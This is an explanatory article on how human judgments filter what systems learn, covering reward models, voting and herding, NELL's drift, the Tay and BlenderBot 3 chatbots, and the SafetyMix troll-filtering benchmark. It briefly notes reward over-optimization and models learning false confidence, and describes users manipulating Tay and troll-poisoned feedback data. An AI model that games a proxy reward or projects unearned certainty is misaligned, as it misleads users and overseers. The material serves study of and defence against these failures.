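# Human feedback as a filter on what machines learn and write

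## How a human filter works and what limits it

A human filter uses people's judgments to decide which items a system keeps, shows or learns from. An item is a candidate until someone has judged it. Candidates can come from a machine or from another user, and include chatbot replies, encyclopedia articles and facts that a program pulled from a web page.

Many familiar systems use this kind of filter. Researchers corrected NELL, a program that collected facts from the web. The chatbots Tay and BlenderBot 3 learned from the public. OpenAI collects thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users, and Chatbot Arena ranks chatbots by public vote. Volunteers review what others post on Wikipedia and on Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. On X, users rate one another's Community Notes, short corrections that appear under posts.

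Human filters all follow much the same steps. One or more people judge a candidate, and a rule turns their judgments into a decision. The rule may be a single editor's approval, a majority vote, or a minimum score. The decision determines what readers see, what the system learns next, or both.

### Filtering outputs and filtering training data

An error that reviewers miss can do more harm in a model's training data than on a web page. If a web page gives the wrong population for a town, it misinforms the people who read that page, and an editor can fix it by changing one line. If the same figure goes into training data, the model may repeat it in thousands of answers that nobody reviews, and correcting the original line doesn't change those answers. A program that uses its accepted facts to find new ones can also make further mistakes based on the first.

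Preference training, the best-known way to teach a language model from human judgments, adjusts the model to produce more of the kind of replies people rated higher. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides the process into three steps. Developers start with a model that can already follow a user's questions. They then collect human preferences, usually choices between two replies to the same prompt, and use them to train a reward model, a second model that predicts which replies people will like. Finally, the language model writes new replies, the reward model scores them, and training adjusts the language model to produce replies that score higher. People judge only the replies used to train the reward model, which scores the new ones in their place.

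Most reward models rest on a formula known as the Bradley–Terry model. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two replies, the formula gives the chance that a person prefers A:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If two replies have equal scores, the predicted chance that a person prefers either one is 50%. A one-point lead raises the higher-scoring reply's chance to about 73%, and a two-point lead raises it to about 88%. Training adjusts the scores until the replies people chose tend to score higher than the ones they rejected. Only the gap between scores matters, so adding ten points to every reply changes nothing. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on deep learning theory, the score represents whatever aspects of a reply the annotators were using on the examples they saw.

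Annotators can judge replies by the wrong features. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a labeler may reward confidence even when the answer is wrong. A single mistake of this kind would hardly matter, but if many labelers share the habit, the reward model will learn to favor confidence, and the language model will then learn to sound sure of itself even on subjects no labeler looked at. Lambert calls the reward at best a proxy for the real objective and warns that training can over-optimize it. The choice of examples also matters. If every rejected reply was obviously bad, the comparisons teach the model little about subtle truthfulness.

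Developers can avoid some of these limits where a machine can check the answer, as with a sum or code that must pass a test. Lambert describes a newer kind of training that rewards models for passing such checks. Developers still rely mainly on human preferences for tone, style and other qualities that are hard to write a test for.

### Precision and the two kinds of error

Suppose a program proposes 10,000 candidate facts, of which 5,700 (57%) are correct and 4,300 are wrong. If reviewers accept 90% of the correct candidates and 20% of the wrong ones, 5,130 correct candidates and 860 wrong ones pass the filter.

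Precision is the share of accepted items that are correct. Here it is 5,130 out of 5,990, or about 86%, up from 57% before review. The reviewers accepted 860 wrong facts (false acceptances) and rejected 570 correct ones (false rejections).

Precision alone can make a filter look better than it is. A reviewer who accepted only ten facts, all of them certain, and rejected the other 9,990 would score 100%. Precision also depends heavily on the share of candidates that are correct. If the same reviewers, with equal skill, received a batch in which only 10% were correct, they would accept 900 correct facts and 1,800 wrong ones, for a precision of 33%. Precision falls because the reviewers see many more wrong candidates, which is a reason to worry about any change that makes bad candidates easy to produce.

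### Review capacity

Review also takes time. If each of the 10,000 candidates needs five judgments of a minute and a half each, the job takes 1,250 hours, or about 31 working weeks for one person. Review capacity, the number of judgments the available people can make in a given time, is often far less than the job requires.

Say the reviewers can get through only half the candidates. Someone must then decide what happens to the other 5,000.

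- Release them unreviewed, and the accepted set grows to 7,995 facts, of which 5,415 are correct. Precision falls to about 68%, so most of the gain from reviewing has gone.
- Hold them back, and precision stays at 86%, but 2,850 correct facts never appear. Together with the 285 that the reviewers wrongly rejected, the filter has lost more than half of the correct material.

A correct item that nobody judges is also a false rejection, although no reviewer made a mistake. It is easy to overlook because there is no bad decision to complain about. Unjudged items are also common. Glenski and Weninger (2016), in *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments*, studied voting on Reddit, where registered users vote links and comments up or down, and found that most of the comments in their sample never received a vote.

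Companies pay for more human judgments, but *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes large, high-quality sets of human preferences as expensive and slow to collect, even though each judgment is only a choice between two answers.

### Why a vote can beat a single judge

The classic argument for collecting five judgments on an item instead of one is the jury theorem, published in 1785 by the French mathematician the Marquis de Condorcet. It applies to a group choosing by majority vote between two options, one of which is correct. Each voter must have the same probability of being right, above one half, and must be right or wrong independently of the others. Under those conditions, a larger group is more likely to reach a correct majority, and the probability approaches certainty as the group grows.

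If each voter is right 60% of the time, a majority vote among five is right about 68% of the time, among eleven about 75%, and among 101 about 98%. Individual mistakes tend to cancel out, while the voters' slight tendency to be right adds up.

When voters are more likely to be wrong than right, majority voting makes the group less accurate than its members. If each voter is right only 40% of the time, a majority of eleven is right only about 25% of the time, and every extra pair of voters lowers that figure. The theorem also requires that a correct answer exist. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) makes this a condition of all such results, so they can't help with a question of pure taste.

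Voting can explain the reviewers in the example above. Suppose a single reviewer accepts a correct fact three times in four and a wrong fact one time in three, which is not very impressive. Five such reviewers, judging independently and deciding by majority, accept about 90% of the correct facts and 21% of the wrong ones. Changing the number of approvals needed changes the outcome a lot, as these figures for the same 10,000 candidates show:

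| Approvals needed, out of five | Correct facts accepted | Wrong facts accepted | Precision | Correct facts lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5,611 | 2,318 | 71% | 89 |
| 3 | 5,110 | 902 | 85% | 590 |
| 4 | 3,607 | 195 | 95% | 2,093 |
| 5 | 1,353 | 18 | 99% | 4,347 |

The best row depends on the purpose. Someone compiling a list of drug interactions for automatic use might want the bottom row, while someone gathering leads for a human researcher would probably prefer the top one.

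When time is scarce, judging every item once can be better than judging half the items five times each and releasing the rest unread. By the same arithmetic, the first approach would take 250 hours for the whole batch and give a precision of about 75%, while the second would take 625 hours and give 68%.

### Shared errors and copied votes

All of those figures assume that voters make mistakes independently, which real voters rarely do. Secret ballots don't solve this problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that voters who never speak to one another still see the same evidence, use the same concepts and may sit in the same noisy room. Evidence that misleads one of them probably misleads the others.

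A small change to the example shows how much shared errors reduce accuracy. Suppose 80% of questions are ordinary, and each voter gets those right 70% of the time. The other 20% are traps, perhaps because a popular website has the answer wrong, and each voter gets those right only 20% of the time. The average voter is still right 60% of the time, as before. But a huge crowd now gets nearly all the ordinary questions right and nearly all the traps wrong, so its accuracy stops at 80%. With independent errors, 101 voters would have reached 98%. Adding voters cannot raise the 80% limit, but better evidence or voters who rely on different sources could.

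Copying does even more damage. Suppose the first vote is visible and each later voter sometimes copies it instead of thinking. When the first vote is wrong, a later voter can be right only by judging alone and judging well. If voters who judge alone are right 60% of the time, copying just over one vote in six makes each later voter more likely to be wrong than right in that case. A large crowd will then nearly always repeat the first voter's mistake, so it will be right about 60% of the time, the same as a single person judging alone.

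Ordinary voting records cannot show how much people copy each other's votes, because a good comment collects many upvotes without any copying. Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013), in *Social influence bias*, avoided this problem by running a five-month randomised experiment on 101,281 comments on a news site where readers vote comments up or down. They randomly gave each new comment one artificial upvote, one artificial downvote, or no artificial vote. The comments in each group were therefore of about equal quality on average, so any later difference between the groups came from that one vote.

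The artificial upvote made the next viewer 32% more likely to vote the comment up. The effect accumulated, and final ratings averaged 25% higher than those of untouched comments. Aral added in *The Problem With Online Ratings*, in MIT Sloan Management Review, that comments with the artificial upvote were 30% more likely to reach a score of at least 10, on a site where the mean was 1.9.

Artificial downvotes drew some further downvotes but even more upvotes from readers who seemed to think the comment had been treated unfairly, and the final ratings ended up about where they would have been anyway. MIT News reported herding on politics, business, and culture and society, but none on economics, IT, general news or fun.

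At least part of the artificial vote's effect came from people changing their minds, which is the kind of copying that hurts a jury most. Taylor (2013), in *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*, wrote that the team found little evidence that the vote had merely attracted a different, more cheerful set of voters. The team followed the same users over time and saw groups of them change their own proportion of upvotes.

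The 25% figure does not apply to every voting system. Glenski and Weninger ran a similar experiment on Reddit, with 93,019 posts and 96,486 comments, and their results only partly agree. One random upvote raised the final score of posts by 11% on average but did not significantly change the average score of comments. One random downvote lowered the scores of posts by 5% and comments by 37%, with no sign of the offsetting upvotes that Muchnik and colleagues had seen.

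The way the two sites display comments probably accounts for much of the difference. Muchnik and colleagues studied a site that ordered comments by date. Reddit orders them by votes and by default shows only the top 200, so an early downvote can push a comment out of sight, where nobody will upvote it. On such a site, a vote affects who sees a comment as well as what they think of it.

Some evidence also suggests that crowds can recover from false signals of popularity. For *Culling the Herd* (2016), Godinho de Matos, Ferreira and colleagues worked with a telecommunications company that rented films to its customers for $1.30 to $5.20. For 24 weeks, the company shuffled films in a menu of popular titles and altered the number of likes displayed. Films placed too high received 33% fewer new likes than films that belonged in those positions would have, and films placed too low received 30%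 more. Both groups moved back to their proper positions fairly quickly.

The researchers tentatively suggest that customers already knew something about the films, and the false rankings did have less effect on well-known films. This explanation seems plausible, and it is a problem for filters that handle obscure facts or long technical answers, because voters there have the least independent knowledge and the most reason to rely on the score.

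### Load, manipulation and openness

Every filter from NELL to Community Notes has to cope with more candidates than its people can judge. Filters that let strangers vote or contribute also have to cope with manipulation, and the copying experiments show why manipulation can take so little effort. A few early votes may lead some honest users to vote the same way, so an attacker doesn't need to outvote them. Aral noted that deleting the fake votes later does not fully undo the harm, because the real votes that followed them were already biased.

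A site can hide scores for a while to reduce bandwagon voting, an option Reddit gave its moderators in 2013. Hiding scores keeps early votes closer to independent, but it also removes the guidance readers came for. Glenski and Weninger describe the same tradeoff in an earlier experiment, where showing items in random order produced the least biased ratings but also showed people a lot of dull material.

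The other defence is to restrict who may take part. A system is more open when people and programs must meet fewer conditions before their contributions or votes count. Aral describes a comparison of hotel reviews by Dina Mayzlin, Yaniv Dover and Judith Chevalier. Anyone could review a hotel on TripAdvisor, while Expedia accepted reviews only from people who had booked at least one night at the hotel through its site. The share of five-star reviews on TripAdvisor, relative to Expedia, was larger for independent hotels whose owners had only one hotel, which have the most to gain from faking, than for chain hotels. A booking rule means that anyone faking a review must pay for a night's stay, but it also excludes honest guests who booked by telephone.

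How much a filter gains from opening to new contributors depends on how good their candidates are. Suppose newcomers add another 10,000 candidates to the 10,000 from before, and 10% of the new ones are correct. If the reviewers can double their hours, they will accept 900 more correct facts and 1,800 more wrong ones, and precision will drop from 86% to 69%. If they can't, the newcomers' candidates will also take review time away from better ones. If the newcomers were as good as the existing contributors, the same rule change would double the number of correct facts accepted without lowering precision, but it would still require 1,250 more hours of review.

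## NELL, a program that read the web with a few minutes of human correction a day

NELL (Never-Ending Language Learner) was a program that collected facts from web pages and used them to find more facts. Tom Mitchell and his team at Carnegie Mellon University started it in January 2010 and meant it to run day and night, indefinitely. They gave it categories, such as cities and baked goods, and relations, such as which athlete plays for which team, with 10 to 15 correct examples of each. After that, NELL trained mostly on its own output, and people checked very little of it.

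### How NELL accepted a fact

Carlson, Betteridge and colleagues (2010), in *Toward an Architecture for Never-Ending Language Learning*, describe the first version. Four programs proposed candidate facts, each from a different kind of evidence:

- One looked for telling phrases in ordinary text. Whatever follows "mayor of" is probably a city.
- One searched the web for lists and tables that contained known examples, and proposed the other entries.
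- One looked at the words in a name. A name that ends in "peak" is probably a mountain.
- One worked out new relations from old ones. A team that has won the Stanley Cup probably plays in the National Hockey League.

A separate program, the Knowledge Integrator, chose which candidates to accept, and the researchers called the accepted ones beliefs. It accepted a candidate if a single source gave it a probability above 0.9, or if several sources proposed it with less confidence.

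Those probabilities were rough. For text and web lists, the researchers used the formula 1 − 0.5^c, where c is the number of phrases or list layouts that had produced the candidate. One phrase gave a probability of 0.5, three gave 0.875 and four about 0.94. A candidate that appeared only in text therefore needed four different phrases to support it.

The Integrator also checked each candidate against what NELL had already stored. It rejected a name as a city if that name was already in a category that cannot overlap with cities, such as athletes. It rejected a relation if the two names were of the wrong kind.

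The four programs then retrained on the enlarged set of beliefs, and the cycle repeated about once a day. The first version never withdrew a belief, so any mistake it accepted stayed in the training data.

### What happened in 67 days

Carlson and colleagues ran NELL for 67 days, during which it completed 66 cycles and accepted 242,453 beliefs. They divided the run into three equal periods, drew 100 beliefs at random from each, and had several people judge whether each belief was correct. The last column below applies their accuracy estimates to all the beliefs from each period.

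| Cycles | Beliefs accepted | Estimated precision | Wrong beliefs (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–22 | 88,502 | 90% | 8,900 |
| 23–44 | 77,835 | 71% | 22,600 |
| 45–66 | 76,116 | 57% | 32,700 |

Precision over the whole run was about 74%. With a sample of only 100, each estimate could easily be off by six to ten points, so the drop from 71% to 57% may really have been much smaller or larger. The fall from 90% to 57% is too big to be due to chance.

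Most of NELL's categories held up much better than the totals suggest. The researchers checked 25 beliefs from each period for each of 14 categories and relations, and precision for most stayed above 90%. For card games, precision fell from 40% to 20% to zero, while the number of accepted beliefs rose from about 550 in the middle period to nearly 2,500 in the last. The web is full of casino spam, and NELL was filing strings like "deposit casino bonuses free online list" as card games.

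### Semantic drift

Semantic drift is the build-up of errors when a system learns from its own earlier mistakes. The example in the 2010 paper began with a correct belief, that cookies are a baked good.

Many web pages say that cookies, the small files that websites store in a browser, "are enabled in" some program. The text program therefore picked up "are enabled in" as a phrase that follows the name of a baked good. It then proposed "persistent cookies", a kind of browser file, as a baked good. The program that analyzed the words in a name also gave this candidate a high probability, because it ended in "cookies". Since two sources supported the candidate, the Integrator accepted it.

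Agreement between sources was supposed to prevent this. Carlson and colleagues had tried to build programs that make different mistakes, but the same ambiguous word misled both of these. More than half of NELL's beliefs rested on more than one source, so shared mistakes could produce many false beliefs.

Mitchell told reporters that NELL had classified Internet cookies as baked goods, which started "this whole avalanche of mistakes", according to Engadget's *NELL machine learning system could easily beat you at Trivial Pursuit* (2010).

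Precision also fell because NELL extracted the easiest facts first and was left with harder ones. Among emotions, for instance, it found "gladness" and "loneliness" early and "cavilingness" only later. Precision would probably have fallen even without drift. Carlson and colleagues give both explanations but do not estimate how much each contributed.

### Checking rules instead of facts

NELL accepted about 3,600 beliefs a day, and the team planned to give it 10 to 15 minutes of human help a day. If checking a belief takes ten seconds, a person could check 90 in 15 minutes, or 2.5% of the day's total. In the last third of the run, 90 random checks a day would have found about 39 of the nearly 1,500 wrong beliefs NELL accepted daily.

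After every ten cycles of the 67-day run, the researchers took a few minutes to read the inference rules NELL had proposed and approve or reject each one. They did not check individual facts while NELL ran. One rule stated that an athlete in the National Basketball Association plays basketball, which a person can approve without looking up any athletes. The researchers rejected a rule that would have made any blog belonging to a media company a New York newspaper.

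NELL proposed 66.5 new rules in an average round, and the reviewers approved 92% of them, or about 61. Only about 12% of the approved rules, or seven, produced candidates that no other rule had produced, with an average of 69.5 each. In a few minutes of reading, the reviewers therefore let through roughly 500 new candidates. Checking those candidates one at a time, at ten seconds each, would have taken nearly an hour and a half.

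Reviewing rules saves time, but a reviewer who approves a bad rule lets in all of its wrong conclusions at once. The method makes most sense when a person can tell from the rule itself whether it will hold, as with basketball players. It is riskier when a rule sounds sensible but has many exceptions.

The 2010 run is a weak test of the method, though, because fewer than 2,000 of its 242,453 beliefs came from inference rules alone. The rules dealt with relations, and about 95% of all beliefs placed a name in a category instead. The trouble with cookies began with the text phrases, which nobody was reviewing.

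Carlson and colleagues suggested extending review to those phrases. NELL could flag a doubtful one, such as "are enabled in", for a person to check. The check would take seconds and could prevent a series of errors. The researchers cited earlier work in which labelling phrases and similar clues, instead of individual examples, had considerably reduced the human time needed.

### Regular corrections from June 2010

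The team soon began correcting beliefs as well. According to the project's October 2010 description, reproduced on the website History of Information, NELL had by then run for about six months without supervision and collected roughly a third of a million facts, with an estimated precision of 71%. Precision was between 90% and 99% for three quarters of the categories and relations, and between 25% and 60% for many of the others.

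From June, the researchers held a review session every few weeks. They spent about five minutes on each category or relation and marked the most blatant errors in those where NELL was going wrong. NELL then trained on those marks alongside the examples it had labelled itself, so one correction could both remove a bad belief and make the programs less likely to accept similar phrases. In a spot test in July, average precision was about 87%.

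Carnegie Mellon's *NELL*, a page for the general public, describes the work as a few minutes every two weeks. That seems too low if the team spent five minutes on every category and relation. The 67-day run had 178 of them, so each session would have taken almost 15 hours, or about an hour a day if the sessions were two weeks apart. Even that is very little correction for a program that accepted thousands of facts a day.

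The 71% and 87% figures may measure different things, so the rise between them may overstate the effect of human correction. The 71% refers to all the beliefs NELL had collected, so a category with many beliefs counted for more. The 87% is an average "over all categories and relations", which may mean that each counted equally. Calculated that way, the figure before the corrections could already have been around 80%, judging by the ranges the team reported. The team also did not run an uncorrected copy of NELL for comparison, so nobody can tell what would have happened without the corrections.

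The sessions probably helped, because deleting the most blatant errors from a set of facts raises its precision almost by definition. It is much less certain how much the corrections improved what NELL extracted afterwards.

### Growth to 120 million beliefs

By 2018, NELL could also delete beliefs when its confidence in them fell. In *Never-Ending Learning*, Mitchell, Cohen and colleagues (2018) report a collection of about 120 million beliefs. This total is not directly comparable with the 242,453 of 2010 because it includes low-confidence candidates. Using nearly the same test as the original promotion rule, the paper counts 3.81 million high-confidence beliefs as of July 2017. That is about sixteen times the 2010 figure, but only about 3% of the total.

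In the first two years, most of NELL's feedback came from the research team. Later, most came from visitors to the project's website and people who followed NELL on Twitter. Mitchell's talk slides, *Raising a Computer*, give an average of 2.4 pieces of feedback per month for each category or relation.

That comes to 1,467 a month, or 85,088 over 58 months. In the same period, NELL's collection grew to about 89 million beliefs, so people supplied roughly one correction for every thousand beliefs added, or about one for every 24 of the two million high-confidence beliefs. Opening the site to the public brought in more reviewers, but far too few to read every belief.

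Nearly all the feedback flagged wrong beliefs rather than confirming correct ones, which is a sensible way to use scarce time. An unflagged belief may therefore be correct, or it may be one that nobody looked at.

Accuracy improved slowly over the years. Mitchell, Cohen and colleagues (2015), in an earlier paper also called *Never-Ending Learning*, had saved versions of NELL from ten points in its history extract facts from the same web pages. They checked each version's ten most confident new predictions for 31 categories and relations. The November 2014 version did best, with 85% of these predictions correct.

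A harder test in the 2018 paper scored the 1,000 most confident predictions for each of the 31 by mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when correct predictions are nearer the top of the list. The score rose between 2010 and 2016 but stayed below 0.6. NELL had become better at reading but still made many mistakes further down the list. Neither result is directly comparable with the 57% of 2010, which came from a random sample of everything NELL had accepted in that period.

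### Human feedback or consistency checks?

NELL's accuracy depended on both human feedback and automatic consistency checks, such as the rule that nothing can be both an athlete and a city. There is better evidence for the checks than for the feedback. *Never Ending Learning*, a set of slides by Mitchell and Betteridge, reports an experiment with 44 categories and 27 relations over ten cycles. For categories, a program that used only text reached 41% precision, and one that used only web page layout reached 59%. Training the two together, with checks between them, raised precision to 90%. For relations, the figures were 69%, 91% and 95%.

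But ten cycles are too few to show much about drift. In the 67-day run, which used consistency checks from the start, precision was also about 90% over the first 22 cycles and then fell. The checks seem to have kept errors down early on but not stopped them from building up later.

The clearest sign that feedback mattered comes from cycles 100 to 166, when people supplied 31% of all the feedback NELL had received by late 2014. The version from cycle 166 was more precise than the versions tested from cycles 261 to 731. In 2015, Mitchell and colleagues concluded that this burst of feedback had probably raised accuracy temporarily. The test left out every item on which people had given feedback, so NELL must have been better at judging new items, beyond simply deleting the errors people had flagged.

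Cycle 166 was also the earliest version they tested. The size of the boost is unknown because there is no result from just before the burst to compare it with.

After that, human feedback declined while accuracy gradually rose. People may still have contributed to these gains, because old corrections stayed in NELL's training data and could go on helping for years. The team also added new ways of reading, including one that used images, and introduced harder tasks by hand as NELL improved. Nobody ran the same system for years both with and without feedback, so the published results can't show how much of the later improvement came from people and how much from automatic checks.

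Consistency checks are also limited in principle. In 2018, Mitchell and colleagues pointed out that a program learning by itself can detect whether its beliefs agree with one another but not whether they are true. They had found a way to estimate the accuracy of NELL's classifiers from how often the classifiers agreed, and for 15 categories the estimates were off by less than one percentage point on average. Reviewers could have used these estimates to see which categories most needed their five minutes, but the team had not yet built the method into NELL. The method also assumes that the classifiers' errors are mostly independent, and in the cookie example they were not.

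NELL learned many correct names for positions in a sports team, such as "quarterback" and "first base", but for years it also treated phrases ending in "layer" as positions, including "cloud layer". Some phrases with that ending are sports positions, but most are not, and NELL could not easily detect this from its own beliefs. A visitor to the website could flag "cloud layer", but the other wrong phrases would remain until someone found them. A reviewer who could reject the ending itself would remove most of the errors at once, along with the few correct phrases.

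## Tay and BlenderBot 3, chatbots that learned from the public

Microsoft released Tay in 2016 and Meta released BlenderBot 3 in 2022. Both companies wanted their chatbot to improve by talking to the public, but some people tried to make it worse. Both chatbots are now offline, and researchers are still working out how to learn from helpful users without also learning from malicious ones.

### Tay's sixteen hours

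Microsoft launched Tay, a chatbot with the persona of a 19-year-old American woman, on Twitter on 23 March 2016. Its developers built it from anonymized public data and material by professional comedians, according to New America's *The Perfect Tweetstorm*. Fortune (2016) quoted the company's pitch: "The more you chat with Tay the smarter she gets."

Within hours Tay was posting racist and sexist messages and denying the Holocaust. Microsoft took it offline about 16 hours after launch and deleted many of the tweets. Zeus News reported that Tay had posted more than 96,000 tweets in all, or about 100 a minute. At ten seconds per tweet, 17 people reading without a break could just about have checked them all before they were posted.

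Accounts differ on how much automatic filtering Tay had. Fortune reported that Microsoft had apparently not filtered specific terms, while company sources told BuzzFeed News, for *How The Internet Turned Microsoft's AI Chatbot Into A Neo-Nazi*, that Tay had some filters for vulgarity. Both could be roughly right, since a filter for swearing lets through a bigoted sentence made of ordinary words.

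Microsoft apologised on 25 March in a blog post, *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016), and blamed a coordinated attack by some users who exploited a vulnerability in Tay. Less than a week later, the company accidentally switched Tay back on while working on it, and soon took it down again (Snopes, 2016). Microsoft released a successor, Zo, in December 2016 and introduced Copilot, now its main chatbot, in February 2023.

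### What Tay repeated and what it learned

If a user told Tay to "repeat after me", it posted whatever the user typed next, which involved no identifiable learning. Zeus News found that many of Tay's nastiest tweets were copied this way.

It remains unclear whether Microsoft built this command in on purpose. Russell Thomas, then a doctoral student at George Mason University, argued that it was a scripted rule left over from ALICE, an open-source chatbot library. The flyingpenguin blog post *Repeat After Me* treats his analysis as proof, but Thomas was working from outside the company. If he was right, the most notorious tweets resulted from poor software testing, and a chatbot that never learned anything would have posted them too.

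Other tweets were not copies. When a user asked whether the Holocaust had happened, Tay replied that "it was made up". That reply could have come from what other users had taught it that day or from the public data Microsoft started with. Telling which would require knowing what Tay would have answered before launch.

Microsoft's statements don't make clear whether Tay learned its offensive replies from users. In its first email to reporters, which Snopes reproduces, Microsoft wrote "As it learns, some of its responses are inappropriate", which suggests that users had changed how Tay replied. A spokesperson later told eWeek that users had abused Tay's "commenting skills" (*Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants*), which sounds more like misuse of a feature. The popular story that Twitter taught Tay to be a racist in a day may be partly true, but nobody has shown how much of it is.

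### How BlenderBot 3 collected feedback

Meta opened BlenderBot 3 to adults in the United States in August 2022. It could search the internet and store notes about earlier parts of a conversation. Shuster, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *BlenderBot 3*, describe how the public demo collected feedback:

1. Every message from the chatbot had a thumbs-up and a thumbs-down button.
2. A thumbs-down opened a menu of reasons: off topic, nonsensical or incorrect, rude, spam, or other.
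3. The chatbot then posted a stock apology and sometimes asked what it could have done better, so that the user could type a correction.

Users could untick a box if they didn't want Meta to record the conversation. BlenderBot 3 did not change as people talked to it. Meta planned to collect the conversations and retrain the model in large batches, so researchers would have time to filter out bad feedback before it affected the model.

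Users rated only about 7% of the 9,197 messages from the largest version of BlenderBot 3, giving 4% a thumbs-up and about 3% a thumbs-down.

The ratings people did give were reasonably good. Shuster and colleagues showed rated messages from a smaller version of BlenderBot 3 to paid crowdworkers, who agreed with 79% of the public's dislikes and 70% of its likes. The likes were probably more accurate than the 70% suggests, because the researchers counted a message as disliked if any one of three crowdworkers disliked it. If each crowdworker independently disliked one good message in ten, the researchers would have counted 27% of the good messages as disliked.

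People's messages to the chatbot were worse. Crowdworkers judged 31% of them to be bad, and 42% of the bad ones, or about one in eight of all human messages, to be rude or inappropriate. The same people tended to send such messages repeatedly.

### Which corrections helped

A developer can see from a thumbs-down that a reply failed, but not why. BlenderBot 3 wrote a search query, picked out a relevant passage from the results, and then composed an answer, so a bad answer could come from a failure at any of these stages.

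Before the launch, Meta's researchers had tested several kinds of feedback with paid crowdworkers, who chatted with older models and reported what went wrong. Shuster and colleagues give the share of replies that people rated as good after training on each kind:

| Feedback used in training | BlenderBot 2 | SeeKeR |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33.2% | 49.3% |
| Free-text comments | 37.0% | 51.3% |
| Good/bad ratings (best method) | 37.8% | 55.5% |
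| A better final answer | 40.3% | 52.2% |
| Corrections to the stage that failed | 42.0% | 56.7% |
| Stage corrections and ratings together | 47.0% | 59.1% |

Every kind of feedback helped, and corrections to the faulty stage helped more than any other single kind. A corrected search query, for example, can improve many answers that depend on similar searches. NELL's researchers had found a similar advantage in correcting a rule instead of the facts it produced. But the public demo did not collect these corrections. It asked only for a thumbs up or down, a reason from the menu, and sometimes a comment. Casual visitors might not have rewritten a search query even if asked.

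The public's feedback eventually proved useful. *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (2023) describes BlenderBot 3x, a successor that Meta trained on data from the demo. Human evaluators preferred it to BlenderBot 3, but according to the paper, both models' conversations still had problems.

### Simulating trolls

To learn from the public, Meta needed a way to separate helpful users from trolls, people who deliberately give bad input or false ratings. Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022) built a test for this, called SafetyMix, in *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*. They simulated users who each labelled about ten messages as safe or unsafe, then trained a program on those labels to recognize unsafe messages. They already knew the correct labels, so they could measure how much damage the trolls did.

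Simulated helpers always gave the correct label. Half the users in each troll test were trolls of one type:

- Standard trolls gave the wrong label 80% of the time.
- Master trolls did the same but with messages that were hard to classify, such as an insult with no rude words in it.
- Lazy trolls often labelled at random.
- Safe trolls called everything safe, and unsafe trolls called everything unsafe.
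- Gaslight trolls submitted only hard, unsafe messages and called them all safe.

When half the users were standard trolls, 40% of all labels were wrong. Most labels were still correct, and every filtering method depends on that.

### Filtering messages or scoring users

All the methods start the same way. The researchers split the labels into groups, train a model on all but one group, and have it predict the labels in the remaining group. These predictions stand in for the consensus. Each label's score is the probability, between 0 and 1, that the model assigns to the user's choice. A score below 0.5 means the model's prediction differs from the user's choice.

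Suppose Ana and Ben each label five messages. Ana's labels score 0.9, 0.9, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.4. Ben's labels score 0.9, 0.6, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1, so he contradicts the consensus three times out of five.

Filtering single messages removes every label that scores below 0.5, so Ana loses one and Ben loses three. Filtering whole users removes everyone who disagrees with the model too often. If the limit is half of a user's labels, Ben loses all five and Ana keeps all five, including the doubtful one. A combined method removes all of Ben's labels, then Ana's doubtful one.

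Ju and colleagues also tried a softer method, Soft PURR, which blends a label's own score with the average score of the same user's other labels:

blended score = α × (this label's score) + (1 − α) × (average of the user's other scores)

The setting α controls how much the user's record counts. At α = 0.5, Ana's doubtful label scores 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.85, or about 0.63. With a cutoff of 0.5, the method keeps it because her other labels are good. Ben's second label scored 0.6 by itself, but his poor record lowers the score to 0.46, so the method discards the label.

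| Method | Ana's labels discarded | Ben's labels discarded |
|---|---|---|
| Filter single messages | 1 | 3 |
| Filter whole users | 0 | 5 |
| Filter users, then messages | 1 | 5 |
| Soft PURR | 0 | 4 |

In SafetyMix, the combined method worked best against most types of troll. These are the error rates of the trained program, where guessing would give 50%:

| Method | Helpers only | Half standard trolls | Half gaslight trolls |
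|---|---|---|---|
| Keep everything | 4% | 31% | 21% |
| Filter single messages | 5% | 19% | 31% |
| Filter whole users | 6% | 23% | 38% |
| Soft PURR | 4% | 15% | 30% |
| Filter users, then messages | 5% | 12% | 28% |
| Remove troll data with perfect knowledge | 4% | 8% | 5% |

Filtering whole users worked less well than filtering single messages against standard trolls, probably because even these trolls gave the right label one time in five. A user's record was most useful when combined with a check on each message.

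The combined method caught 83% of the standard trolls' bad examples, but only 54% of what it removed was bad. It still cut the error rate from 31% to 12%, so in this test keeping bad examples did more harm than discarding good ones. This could change where good feedback is scarcer.

No method worked against gaslight trolls. Filtering out whole users raised the error rate from 21% to 38%, even though everything it removed in that test was troll material. Ju and colleagues suspect that the model had trouble because it never saw a correctly labelled example of these hard messages. This is worrying because a public chatbot that learns from unlabelled messages is in much the same position. It treats every message as acceptable unless something marks it as bad.

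The benchmark was also small, with only about 200 training messages per run. Ju and colleagues did test Soft PURR on 527 real messages from the BlenderBot 3 demo, and it identified bad messages better than a filter that assessed each message separately. But that test used what people had typed and did not check whether the method could spot dishonest ratings. They also left open whether errors would build up over repeated rounds of training, as they had in NELL.

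### When an honest user looks like a troll

Suppose Ben is honest, and the three messages he disagreed about contain a phrase that most people find harmless but he knows as a coded insult, so he marks the messages unsafe. Every method in the example discards those three labels, which are the most valuable ones he gave.

None of the methods can detect that Ben is right, because they measure only whether a user agrees with a model trained on other users' labels. A small group that sees something everyone else misses gets the same low scores as a group of trolls. Filtering by user makes this worse, because it can also remove labels where Ben agrees with the majority.

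SafetyMix could not measure this loss because its helpers never disagreed with the correct answer, so it contained no honest minority. Even so, most filters slightly raised the error rate when there were no trolls, because they misclassified some helpers' labels as bad.

People could review the disputed labels instead of letting a program delete them. Ju and colleagues mention that Wikipedia's editors already deal with vandals directly, but they did not test a similar arrangement. Human review would also take up reviewers' time, which the automatic filter was supposed to save.

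### Complaints in ordinary conversations

Because few people press rating buttons, researchers have looked for feedback in the conversation itself. A user who writes "Could you label the y-axis?" points out a fault in the previous reply without thinking of it as a rating.

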